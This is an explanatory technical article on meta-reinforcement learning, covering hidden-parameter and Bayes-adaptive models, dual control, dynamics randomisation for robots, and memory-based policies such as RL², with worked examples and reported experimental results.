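# Meta-reinforcement learning for fast adaptation to new environment dynamics

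## Acting well when the environment's parameters are hidden

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related environments so that it can adjust quickly to a new one. The environments might be simulated robots with different masses, floors with different friction, or simulated HIV patients whose bodies respond differently to treatment. An agent that has practised on hundreds of floors, rather than just one, can learn how floors vary and what to do in its first seconds on an unfamiliar one.

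Underneath this sits ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state s (for a robot arm, the joint angles and speeds), the agent chooses an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s' with probability T(s' | s, a). The function T is the dynamics. A reward function R gives each step a number r, positive or negative. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing each action in each state, and an episode is one run from a starting state to its end. The agent's aim is a high expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards along the episode:

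G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, except at γ = 1, where all rewards count equally. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so in a single MDP a policy that uses only the current state can be as good as any other. This is no longer true when the agent could face any of several different dynamics and doesn't know which.

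### The hidden-parameter model

*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) formalizes this situation, using the example of swinging a bat. Bats differ in length and weight, but someone who has swung several should not have to learn to swing the next one from scratch. The model adds one argument, φ, to the dynamics, which become T(s' | s, a, φ). Here φ is a short list of numbers, such as the bat's length and weight. (The 2013 paper uses θ, and other papers use other letters.) At the start of each new task, φ is drawn from a prior distribution P(φ), and the agent never observes its value. φ is therefore the hidden parameter, and an environment family is the set of all environments it can produce, together with the prior.

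The definition assumes that a bounded number of hidden quantities completely specifies the dynamics. These quantities must stay constant for the whole task, so the definition doesn't cover a motor that weakens halfway through an episode. The agent must also know when a new task starts, as a batter knows when someone hands over a new bat, and the reward function must be the same across the family. Under these assumptions, the environment is an ordinary MDP for any one value of φ, and an agent that knew φ could solve it with standard methods.

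Environments in a family can also differ in their rewards or starting states, and much of the literature hides only the goal. In the running example from *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023), an agent has to find a target somewhere on a circle, and the dynamics never vary. The same mathematics covers hidden goals and hidden dynamics, but the difficulty can be quite different. Ordinary movement often reveals friction, while an agent may get no information about where the goal is until it gets there.

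Some hidden parameters hardly affect which action is best. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested their model on cart-pole, a standard problem in which a cart must keep a pole upright by moving left or right, and they varied the pole's mass and length. The model predicted changes in the pole's angular velocity with about a sixth of the squared error of a model that pooled data from all the poles. But for every pole they used, the best behaviour was to move the cart in the direction the pole was falling, so knowing φ more accurately did not help. In *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Killian, Konidaris and colleagues (2017) built a small navigation problem in which the hidden parameter matters much more. It decides, among other things, whether the action "north" moves the agent up or down, so averaging across instances gives no useful prediction.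 After only one episode of exploration, an agent that modelled the hidden parameter outperformed one that assumed the same dynamics for every instance.

Adapting to φ is therefore useful only if the best action changes with it. If it doesn't, a single well-trained policy is enough.

### Episodes, trials and what counts towards the score

Meta-reinforcement learning has two layers of learning. In the slow layer, called meta-training or the outer loop, an optimiser adjusts a set of meta-parameters θ over a large number of environments from the family. In the fast layer, called adaptation or the inner loop, the agent changes its behaviour in response to what happens in one new environment. Meta-training produces the adaptation procedure, which Beck and colleagues write as a function f with meta-parameters θ. This function takes the record of states, actions and rewards so far (the context) and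 returns a policy.

Adaptation may continue over more than one episode. A trial is one or more consecutive episodes in the same environment. Between episodes, the robot returns to its starting position, but φ stays the same and the agent keeps its memory. Each new trial begins with a new draw of φ.

Suppose a trial has H episodes, numbered from 0, and write G(k) for the return of episode k. The objective that Beck and colleagues give for meta-training is then

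J(θ) = E[ G(K) + G(K+1) + … + G(H−1) ]

where the expectation runs over environments from the family and over everything random that happens within the trial. The number K is the number of free exploration episodes. Whatever the agent does before episode K costs it nothing in the score, so it can take risks there that it would never take if the results counted. In its simplest form the algorithm MAML, which adapts by taking gradient steps, has K = 1 and H = 2: one episode to learn from and one that counts. The method of Killian and colleagues likewise gathers a whole exploratory episode in each new environment before it first tunes its model.

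With K = 0 there is no free period, and the return counts from the first action. This is the relevant case for adapting within the first episode, because a robot on an unfamiliar floor, or a patient on an unfamiliar drug, gets no practice period. But K = 0 does not guarantee good behaviour in that episode. If the trial has twenty episodes, an agent can earn a higher total return by giving up much of the reward in the first to do better in the other nineteen, and Beck and colleagues note that longer horizons favour more exploration. If only the first episode matters, H should be set to 1 as well.

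An evaluation with K = 1 can make an agent look very good at adapting while excluding the phase in which it identified the environment's hidden parameters.

### Why the current state is not enough

When a robot pushes a box in the same way from the same state on two different floors, the box ends up in two different places, so the current state alone no longer determines the probabilities of what happens next. This makes the problem partially observable. Beck and colleagues formulate it as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which the agent's observations may leave out part of the true state. Here the true state is the pair (φ, s), and the agent observes s, its previous action and its previous reward, but not φ.

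Acting with hidden parameters is an unusually easy kind of POMDP because, as Doshi-Velez and Konidaris point out, the parameters don't change as the agent acts, which makes them considerably simpler to infer. What the agent learns about the floor at step 3 is still true at step 300, whereas in a general POMDP the hidden state can change, so old evidence may no longer hold.

The theory of POMDPs says that the best policy depends either on the whole history or on a summary of it that loses nothing relevant. One such summary is the belief b, a probability distribution over φ given the context. It starts at the prior, and after each step the agent updates it by Bayes' rule:

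b'(φ) ∝ b(φ) T(s' | s, a, φ)

The agent updates its belief by multiplying the current probability of each candidate value of φ by the probability of what just happened under that value, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. If the reward function also varies, the agent multiplies by the probability of the reward as well. Suppose a hard push sends a box sliding too far 80% of the time on a slippery floor and 20% of the time on a rough one. If the agent starts with even odds, seeing the box slide too far once raises the probability of "slippery" to 0.80, and seeing it again raises it to about 0.94. If an action has the same consequences on both floors, both probabilities are multiplied by the same number and the belief doesn't change, so how fast the agent learns depends on which actions it chooses.

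A good policy has to take that into account, and there is a neat construction for doing so. Treat the pair (s, b) as the state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, credits Duff with the resulting model, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the pair has the name "hyper-state". The expected reward and the odds of each next hyper-state depend only on the present hyper-state and the action, so the Markov property is back, and the standard equation for an optimal value applies:

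V(s, b) = maxₐ E[ r + γV(s', b') ]

The expectation is over φ drawn from the belief b and then s' drawn from T(s' | s, a, φ). With a fixed number of steps, V also depends on how many remain. The b' on the right-hand side accounts for the value of information. An action that earns less now can still be optimal because it leads to a belief from which the agent will do better later. The agent therefore needs no separate curiosity bonus, and information that would not change any later decision has no value.

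The Bayes-optimal policy attains this maximum. It has the highest expected return under the prior over environments, including the value of the information its actions reveal. Beck and colleagues observe that this policy maximises the meta-training objective with K = 0.

### Ten pushes on an unknown floor

In a small example, a robot pushes ten boxes along a floor, one after another, and then the episode ends. The floor's friction is high or low with equal probability. A gentle push moves a box a short distance in either case, earns 1 point, and reveals nothing about the friction. A hard push earns 3 points if friction is high, because the box reaches a far mark, and loses 3 if friction is low, because the box overshoots it. Either outcome reveals the friction. Failure is recoverable, since the robot only loses points and moves on to the next box. A crash that ended the episode would change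 the calculation completely. Rewards are not discounted.

| Policy | Return, high friction | Return, low friction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gentle | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always hard | 30 | −30 | 0 |
| One hard push, then the right choice | 30 | 6 | 18 |
| Told the friction in advance | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The fixed robust policy is to always push gently, which is safe on both floors. If only the worst case matters, it is the best policy in the table, because it guarantees 10, while the adaptive policy can end up with 6. But it gives up a lot of reward whenever friction is high.

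The agent that is told the friction has a policy π(a | s, φ), which takes the hidden parameter φ as an input. It never has to find out the friction, so no agent without that input can beat its average of 20, and in this example none can match it.

The adaptive policy makes one hard push and then the right choice. It has no access to φ, so from the second push onwards it relies on the context. It averages 18, which is 2 less than the informed agent, because it has to infer φ. The whole gap comes from the low-friction floor, where the opening push loses 3 instead of earning 1. That floor occurs half the time, so the difference of 4 averages out to 2. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) notes that the Bayes-optimal policy tends to earn less than the optimal policy of the true MDP, because some of its actions go on identifying the environment.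 A well-trained agent should therefore be expected to average 18, not 20.

The Bayes-optimal policy pushes hard at once, and its expected total of 18 is the best available. With n pushes left and even odds, a hard push earns 0 on average and reveals the hidden parameter. The remaining n − 1 pushes then earn either 3 each or 1 each, so pushing hard first earns 2(n − 1) on average, against n for staying gentle. Staying gentle is better with one push left, the two plans are equal with two, and pushing hard is better with three or more. Waiting doesn't help, because a gentle push gives no information and each one made before the hard push lowers the expected total by 1.

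An agent that looks only one push ahead does much worse. A hard push averages 0 and a gentle push earns 1, so it picks the gentle push. Even if it updates its belief flawlessly, the gentle push gives it no new information, so it makes the same choice nine more times and finishes with 10.

Thompson sampling, a popular rule, also does worse than planning here. The agent draws one candidate from its belief and acts as though that candidate were true. If it keeps the same draw for the whole episode, then half the time it pushes hard ten times and scores 0 on average, and half the time it pushes gently ten times and scores 10. Its average score is 5, which is worse than not exploring. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that such rules can perform well when episodes repeat under the same dynamics. But they object that the rules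 do not model how actions affect future beliefs, and that this hurts most in a single, ongoing run.

In the same example with K = 1 and H = 2, the agent pushes hard once in the unscored episode, learns the friction, and collects the full 20 on average in the scored one. The score no longer includes any loss from learning the friction, even though the hard push can still send the box onto the floor.

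### Steering and probing

Long before meta-reinforcement learning, Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced control engineering to dual control, the idea that an action both steers a system and probes it. Klenske and Hennig treat dual control and Bayesian reinforcement learning as the same idea. They distinguish dual control from ordinary adaptive control, which considers only past observations, because dual control also takes future observations into account.

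Their simplest case has a single number x that the controller wants at zero. It changes by x' = ax + bu + noise, where u is the control, a is known and b is not. The cost of a step is x'² + Uu², so that effort costs something too. If b were known, the best single step would be

u = −abx / (U + b²)

Now let the controller hold a belief about b with mean μ and variance σ². One option is to put μ in place of b and ignore the uncertainty, which control engineers call certainty equivalence. When μ is badly wrong, this can produce large overshoots. The more careful option is to minimise the expected cost of the next step, which gives

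u = −aμx / (U + μ² + σ²)

The extra σ² shrinks the action when the controller is unsure, which also limits how much the controller learns about b. With noise variance Q, the variance of b after the step is σ²Q / (u²σ² + Q). If σ² = 4 and Q = 1, a control of u = 1 cuts the variance to 0.8, while u = 0.1 leaves it at about 3.85. High uncertainty therefore leads to small actions, which keep the uncertainty high. The literature calls this the turn-off phenomenon, and it is the continuous version of the robot that pushes gently forever. Klenske and Hennig show that probing appears once the controller plans at least two steps ahead. In their worked example, the expected cost is lowest at controls on either side of zero rather than at zero.

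In *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, Tse (1974) simulated a less tidy problem, a linear system with six unknown parameters. He compared an approximate dual controller, which probes on purpose, with a certainty-equivalence controller, which does not, and with an optimal controller that knew the parameters. Over twenty runs, the average costs were 6 for the informed controller, 14 for the dual controller and 114 for the certainty-equivalence controller. On a second task with a harder target, they were 15, 28 and 104. The controllers ranked in the same order as in the friction example.

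Oddly, certainty equivalence did better on the harder task in those figures. Tse attributes this to accidental learning. The harder target forced the controller to take larger actions, which happened to reveal the parameters. The dual controller used more of its control effort early when the task made learning more valuable.

Tse used one set of six true parameters throughout, each between about 1.3 and 2.8 standard deviations from its mean in the controller's prior. A controller that treats the prior mean as correct will perform badly when the true values are this far from it. The gap therefore shows that probing can matter enormously, but it does not estimate how much probing matters on average over the prior.

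The dual controller also took 45 seconds a run on the computers of the day, compared with 6 for certainty equivalence, and it was only an approximation. Exact solutions are infeasible for nearly all problems because the plan has to cover every belief the agent might come to hold. With two possible frictions, a belief is a single number, but with an unknown mass, friction and motor strength, it is a distribution over a three-dimensional space. Working backwards from the end of the episode gives the exact answer in principle, but it is feasible in practice only for short horizons, according to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019). *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) still describes exact dual control as tractable only for relatively small problems.

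Meta-reinforcement learning replaces the calculation with training. It needs a supply of environments to practise in, but no formula for the prior or explicit plan through the space of beliefs. Beck and colleagues explain that the agent may learn to model the prior implicitly from those environments. If meta-training with K = 0 fully succeeds, the agent behaves like the Bayes-optimal policy, because that policy has the highest score. Training may not get that far, but when it does, the heavy computation is finished before deployment. *VariBAD* (2019), for example, learns to infer the environment and to act on its belief together, so it needs no planning at test time.

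The solution is optimal relative to the agent's prior belief, as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) states, and in meta-reinforcement learning that prior is whatever mix of environments the designer trained the agent on. In the friction example, an opening hard push is worth making only if the probability of high friction is above 1/6. An agent trained on an even mix of floors will still open with a hard push in a warehouse where only one floor in twenty has high friction. It will average 7.2 points an episode there, while an agent that never tested the friction would average 10.

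## Choosing the training environments

Designers choose which simulator parameters vary, over what range, and how often each value occurs. These choices set the agent's prior, and therefore its initial assumptions about an unfamiliar floor.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a policy entirely in simulation, then ran it on a real robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. Their method, dynamics randomisation, draws new physical parameters for the simulator at the start of each episode and trains one policy for the highest average return over the draws.

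### From a list of differences to a distribution

The first step is to list everything that may differ between the simulator and the deployed system, or between deployments. Peng and colleagues listed 95 parameters: the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of each joint, the puck's mass, friction and damping, the height of the table, the controller's gains (how strongly it corrects errors), the time between actions and the noise in the sensors.

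The designer then decides which of these parameters to hide from the policy. If a sensor can measure a parameter reliably in deployment, the policy should get it as an input so that the agent doesn't have to infer it. The rest are hidden parameters, but other networks can still use them during training. Peng and colleagues gave the true values to a second network, which estimates returns during training and isn't used on the robot, so that the policy would get better feedback.

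Each hidden parameter needs a range and a distribution. Peng and colleagues let each part of the arm weigh from a quarter to four times its default mass, and the puck from 0.1 to 0.4 kg (the real one weighed about 0.2 kg). They drew masses on a logarithmic scale, so a part was as likely to be lighter than default as heavier. A uniform draw between 0.25 and 4 times the default mass would have made a part heavier than default 80% of the time.

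Before training, a designer can check whether the agent can distinguish parameter values from its observations by running the same actions in two simulated environments that differ in one parameter and comparing the readings. Changes in two parameters sometimes cancel. A cart with twice the mass and twice the motor force accelerates exactly as before, so the agent can learn only the ratio of the two, which is harmless if the best action depends only on that ratio. Noise can also hide a difference. If the readings for two values differ by d and each reading has independent noise with standard deviation σ, averaging n readings reduces the noise to σ/√n, so it takes about (σ/d)² readings to reduce it to d. If the noise is five times the difference, the agent needs about 25 readings, a quarter of one of Peng's 100-step episodes. Averaging does not remove a sensor error that stays constant through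 the episode. When two values produce identical readings but require different actions, more training won't help, and the designer has to add a sensor, give the agent more time to observe or accept a compromise.

### Why memory matters

When the same state can occur on a rough floor and a slippery one, a policy without memory has to treat both alike, so training steers it towards whatever does best on average. In the ten-box example, that means pushing gently every time, which scores 10 points. A policy with memory can learn to test the floor first and average 18 points.

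Peng and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy directly. Their recurrent network carries an internal memory from step to step.

| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, randomised training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last 8 states and actions as input, randomised training | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, randomised training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
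| No memory, no randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation made a larger difference than memory. The memoryless policy did fairly well because it could see where the puck had stopped and push it again, which doesn't require knowing the friction. Memory seems to help further, but with 12 runs the 67% has a standard error of 14 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Peng and colleagues also stuck a packet of chips under the real puck to change how it slid, and the recurrent policy still succeeded 91% of the time. They report this test only for the recurrent policy, so it is evidence of robustness but doesn't show how much memory contributed.

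### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

If the training range for a dynamics parameter excludes the true value, the agent cannot correct its belief about that parameter. Under Bayes' rule, a value that starts with zero probability stays at zero regardless of the evidence. A neural network doesn't follow the rule exactly, but it hasn't been trained to respond sensibly to values outside its training range.

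Peng and colleagues tested the effect of holding parts of the simulation fixed while randomising everything else. Success on the real arm fell from 89% with full randomisation to 64% with fixed link masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% with no sensor noise. The two largest drops came from action timing and sensor noise, which a designer thinking only about masses and friction could easily overlook.

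Training on a very wide range of environments can remove the behaviour the designer wants. Suppose that, in the ten-box example, one training floor in ten is sheer ice, where a hard push loses 100 points, and that the rest divide equally between high and low friction. Opening with a hard push now averages 7.1 points, against 10 for staying gentle, so the Bayes-optimal agent never tests the floor. If no deployed robot ever meets ice, the designer has given up 8 of the 18 points for protection the robot didn't need. A wider range also gives the agent more possibilities to rule out and the optimiser a harder problem to solve.

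### Letting performance set the ranges

Ranges set by hand can become outdated. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) retested a policy that OpenAI had earlier trained, with ranges tuned by hand over months, to turn a block in a robot hand. The policy had originally averaged 18.8 successful turns in a row, out of a maximum of 50, but it averaged 4.0 on the modified hand. The researchers presume that changes to the hardware and simulation caused the drop.

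Their remedy was automatic domain randomisation, which starts from a single simulated environment, calibrated to the real robot, and widens the parameter ranges as the policy improves. For each hidden parameter φᵢ, the algorithm keeps a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound hᵢ, equal at first, and draws φᵢ uniformly between them. In some episodes, it tests the policy by setting one parameter to one of its bounds, drawing the others as usual and counting the policy's successes. Once it has enough counts for that bound, it averages them. It moves the bound outward by a fixed step if the average is above a high threshold, and back in if the average is below a low threshold. A policy that does well at every bound may still fail when several parameters are extreme at once, a case these tests seldom cover.

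Akkaya and colleagues measure overall width as the average of log(hᵢ − lᵢ) over the parameters. On the block task, they trained one policy with hand-set ranges and another with automatic ones, keeping training time and all other settings the same. The automatic ranges ended up at least 1.6 times as wide on average. In simulation the two policies scored almost the same, 42.5 with hand-set ranges and 40.5 with automatic ones. On the real hand, the policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 2.7 and the one trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. Another policy, trained with automatic ranges for much longer, averaged 32.0 on the real hand. Each real-hand average is over ten trials.

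The policy trained on gradually widening ranges also learned faster than new policies trained on fixed ranges from the start. The wider the fixed ranges, the longer those policies took to learn.

For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the sequence of moves and the hand had to carry them out. The best policy solved a fully scrambled cube, which took 43 turns and flips, in two of ten runs when the cube had sensors inside and in none with cameras alone. It was trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

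### Did the hand learn during the episode?

A policy may cope with many environments because it is robust, without identifying which one it is in. To test whether their policy identified its environment, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated episodes of cube flips and interfered after the tenth and thirtieth flips. Without interference, the time per flip fell to about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took. This speedup alone proves little, because the cube starts in an awkward random position and the hand soon moves it into a better one.

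The memory reset is more informative because it erases only the network's internal memory and leaves the cube, the hand and the physics unchanged. Flips immediately became slower and then sped up again, as expected if the memory held useful information about the environment. The slowdown was much smaller than the delay on the first flip, so a good part of the early improvement came from the cube's position.

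When the experimenters changed the physics and left the memory alone, flips also slowed and then recovered, and failures rose more than after a reset. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy was still acting on the old physics. In another test, they disabled a random joint partway through. The failure rate jumped and then declined, but the policy never quite caught up with one that had a disabled joint from the start. They suggest that the memory may have become fixed in its early state, or that the other policy may have had more flips in which to learn. The flip times come only from episodes that reached 50 flips, which keeps the set of environments constant but leaves out episodes where adaptation failed altogether.

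Akkaya and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict physical parameters from the policy's memory. At the start of an episode, the classifiers did no better than chance. Within seconds, their accuracy was above 80% for whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, but only 50 to 60% for its mass. The team thinks mass matters less to how the hand turns the cube. On the block task, policies trained on wider ranges held more information about size (classifier accuracy was 68% for the narrowest range and 83% for the widest), though they had also trained for longer.

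All of these tests took place in simulation. The team also tried the policy on the real hand with a rubber glove on, with fingers tied, and with a toy giraffe prodding it. The policy kept working, but the team did not measure how well.

### Generating the rules as well as the numbers

Ranges can only vary what the designer thought to make a parameter. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent trained in environments whose rules differed too. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added "production rules" to XLand, the simulated 3D world of *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). An XLand task combines a game, a physical layout and any other players. One production rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The task can hide a whole rule, or only its objects or condition,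 so the agent has to experiment. The system can produce more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the largest training pool held 25 billion.

During training the agent had between one and six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds in each task, and its memory carried over from one to the next. (The paper swaps the two words, and calls the single run a trial.)

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach anything, so Bauer and colleagues tried two automatic curricula. One compares the agent's score on a candidate task with that of a policy that does nothing, and keeps the task only if the scores meet certain conditions. The other maintains an archive of tasks with high estimated regret, which is the gap between what the agent earned and what it could have earned. A new task enters if its regret exceeds the lowest in the archive. The regret estimate uses only the last episode of the trial, which favours tasks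 that the agent still handles badly after a chance to adapt. Both curricula strongly outperformed uniform sampling, and the archive did better when the agent had many episodes. However, both reduce the designer's control over the prior, since the agent practises on the curriculum's mix of tasks instead of the original pool's.

Larger networks scored higher, especially when they had more episodes to adapt, although the largest was not always the best choice after adjusting for the amount of computation. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results on unseen tasks than training on 200 million, and the larger network improved more. However, a network with 265 million parameters in its core, trained from scratch, did worse than one with 23 million. It did clearly better only after Bauer and colleagues used distillation, in which the large network spends the early part of training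 learning to match the action probabilities of a smaller, already trained one. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run per setting, which Bauer and colleagues justify by the low variation they saw between runs.

On 1,000 unseen tasks from the same generator, extra episodes improved the agent's score in more than 80% of cases. Bauer and colleagues then gave the agent and human players 30 hand-made tasks. Both improved with repetition, and the agent's scores rose at least as steeply as the humans' on most tasks. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so comparing rates of improvement is fairer than comparing the scores themselves. Humans could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but the agent could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, which shows that even an enormous generated task space can leave gaps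 in what the agent learns.

Later, in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) end their history of the field with the Adaptive Agent, which they treat as representative of large-scale general agents. They examine how distillation and the automatic curriculum contribute to its abilities. They also caution that, without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to tell how far such agents' abilities amount to genuine meta-learning.

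### Worlds with no theme at all

In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) object that many generated training sets vary only surface details, such as textures or sub-goals, and not the core dynamics. Their generator, AnyMDP, produces decision processes without physics, with up to 128 numbered states, five actions, and random transitions and rewards, so both the dynamics and the reward are hidden from the agent.

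Purely random tables tend to produce trivial problems, because an agent that acts at random soon reaches the good states. AnyMDP prevents this by ranking the states. An agent acting at random can move only a limited number of ranks at a time, and the top state must be worth more than any starting state by a set margin. As a result, the chance of finding a state by random action falls exponentially with its rank. Because the whole table is known, standard methods can compute the optimal policy exactly. Wang and colleagues trained their model, OmniRL, to predict the optimal action from the context.

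The main run used 512,000 sequences of 12,000 steps each. On unseen 32-state worlds, OmniRL closed 90% of the gap between a random policy and an optimal one. The same method trained on Garnet, an older generator without the ranking, closed 42%. OmniRL also adapted to standard test problems it had not been trained on, usually in far fewer steps than ordinary reinforcement learning needs, but it did not always perform as well. On a pendulum under normal gravity it reached 73%, compared with 98% for PPO, a widely used algorithm trained only on that task.

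Wang and colleagues kept the number of training sequences at 128,000 and varied only the number of distinct worlds the sequences came from. The gain below is the percentage by which the model's error in predicting the optimal action falls as the context grows.

| Distinct worlds | Best gain, training worlds | Best gain, unseen worlds | Steps to an 80% gain, unseen worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 81% | 18% | not reached |
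| 1,000 | over 65% | 38% | not reached |
| 10,000 | at least 87% | 84% | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | at least 84% | at least 85% | 5,100 |

With 100 worlds, the model could apparently memorise them all and use the context only to recognise which one it was in. This worked after only 880 steps in a familiar world but failed in an unfamiliar one. With 10,000 or more worlds, memorising was no longer enough, and the model learned how to learn an unfamiliar world from the context. Akkaya and colleagues had similarly conjectured, in their work on the robot hand, that adaptation emerges once there are too many environments for the network to store a solution to each.

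The unseen worlds came from the same generator as the training worlds, so this test measures interpolation, and the threshold of 10,000 training worlds is specific to 16-state worlds and this model. Going from 10,000 to 128,000 hardly raised the best gain but slowed adaptation. Wang and colleagues say that long adaptation comes with generality and recommend judging agents by their performance late in a long context. A robot that must adapt within its first episode cannot wait that long, because 5,100 steps would fill 51 of Peng's pushing episodes. Training such a robot on environments it will never meet in deployment can make it adapt too slowly.

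## Adapting through memory in recurrent and transformer policies

The most direct way to help an agent adapt to a new environment is to give its policy a memory and train the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its score over whole trials. After meta-training, the network's weights stay fixed and only the contents of its memory change, so the memory holds everything the agent learns about an unfamiliar floor or rule. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent and the recurrent policy on Peng's robot arm both work this way.

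### A learning rule stored in the weights

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its usual name. It uses a recurrent network whose memory is a list of numbers h, called the hidden state. At each step, the network receives the current state s, the last action a, the last reward r, and a flag d that is 1 if the last step ended an episode and 0 otherwise. It combines these with the old h to produce a new h, which determines the probabilities of the next action.

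The inputs other than s supply evidence about φ. A box that slid half a metre may have been pushed gently on a slippery floor or hard on a rough one, so the network needs its last action to interpret the slide. The reward input is essential when tasks differ in their rewards. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, published nearly the same method in the same month and tested it on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options ("arms") with unknown payouts. When they removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

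In RL², h carries over between the episodes of a trial, with the flag marking each jump back to a starting state, and it returns to its initial value when a new trial begins. Wang and colleagues drew a new environment for every episode, so they reset the memory every episode and left out the flag. The whole procedure is short:

```
repeat until training ends:
    for each trial in a batch:
        draw φ from the prior; set h to its initial value
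        for episode = 1 to H:
            put the environment in a starting state   (φ and h stay)
            for each step until the episode ends:
                h ← update(h, s, last a, last r, d)
                draw a from the policy's probabilities given h
                apply a; record r and the next s
    adjust the weights to raise the expected return of a whole trial
```

In deployment, the last line is omitted and the rest runs as before. The adjustment can use any standard policy-optimisation method. Duan and colleagues used TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. Wang and colleagues used an actor-critic method, which makes an action more likely if the rewards after it exceed a learned estimate of them.

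The designer trains the network only to increase total reward, without requiring it to estimate friction. Suppose that, in the ten-box example, the network starts with a hard push and loses 3 points. It then scores better in trials where it switches to gentle pushes than in trials where it keeps pushing hard. After a gain of 3, it scores better if it keeps pushing hard. The optimiser therefore strengthens whatever in h distinguishes a loss from a gain, and connects it to the right kind of push. After enough updates, the weights contain a rule for learning about floors. Exploration develops in the same way, and Hoppmann and Scholz describe it as implicit in the objective, because an agent that has to score over several episodes benefits from quickly finding out which environment it is in.

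Wang and colleagues isolated this effect with an eleven-armed bandit that lasts five steps and in which only the rewards are hidden. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the arm that pays 5. On the first step, the eleventh arm pays 0.55 on average and any other pays 1.4, so an agent that maximizes only its next reward never pulls the eleventh. The trained agent pulled it once and then pulled the arm that pays 5 four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the ordinary arms in turn until one pays 5 would average 11. Thompson sampling searched in roughly that way, even with the correct prior.

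Duan and colleagues also tested RL² in environments with hidden dynamics. Each environment had 10 states and 5 actions, with randomly drawn transition probabilities and rewards, and each episode lasted 10 steps. The table compares RL²'s average total reward with that of the best hand-designed algorithm for each trial length.

| Episodes in the trial | RL² | Best hand-designed method | Difference |
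|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 156.2 | 150.2 | +4% |
| 25 | 445.7 | 427.8 | +4% |
| 50 | 936.1 | 930.7 | +1% |
| 75 | 1,428.8 | 1,449.2 | −1% |
| 100 | 1,913.7 | 1,973.9 | −3% |

Ten episodes give the agent 100 steps to learn about 50 state-action pairs, an average of two tries each, which is too little data to estimate the dynamics well. Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² does better here because it stops exploring sooner and uses what it has learned. Its advantage disappears with longer trials, which they attribute to training becoming harder.

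### Memory as an approximate belief

To score as well as the Bayes-optimal policy, a network must end up in different memory states whenever two contexts require different actions, but it doesn't have to store the whole belief. In the ten-box example, three memory states are enough: friction unknown, high and low. In a bandit whose arms pay either 1 or 0, a count of the successes and failures on each arm is sufficient.

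Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether trained networks come close to the Bayes-optimal solution. They used 14 small tasks with known exact solutions: ten in which the network predicted the next observation, such as a coin flip, and four two-armed bandits. Every episode lasted 20 steps, and they trained ten networks per task. On the prediction tasks, they gave the network and the exact Bayesian solution the same observations and measured how far their predicted probabilities differed. On the bandits, they compared rewards, since several policies can be equally good. In both cases, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the exact solution. Networks from different training runs behaved differently early in training, then converged on the same behaviour.

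Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memories with the Bayesian solution's by fitting a translation from a network's hidden state to the statistics that the Bayesian solution keeps. The translated state led to the same outputs. The reverse translation often failed, probably because the networks store more information than the task requires. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave a network in two different states. The match between memory states is weaker evidence than the match in behaviour, because even untrained networks produced the memory match on the bandit tasks. A large random network tends to give every history its own state, so a good enough translator can recover the counts from that state.

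None of these tasks is a control problem with hidden dynamics. Mikulik and colleagues also say that their conclusion requires a network that can represent the optimal policy and training that converges to it. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives essentially the same conditions. These conditions can fail. In the random environments of Duan and colleagues, hand-designed methods beat RL² at 75 and 100 episodes, so the trained network cannot have been Bayes-optimal for total reward there.

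A network that meets both conditions may still not behave as its designer wants. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that a Bayes-optimal agent considers only the expected return, so it ignores the risk of the hard first push in the ten-box example. It also acts in unfamiliar situations as if it knew the probability of each outcome. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that, in tests on basic decision problems, made agents sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge.

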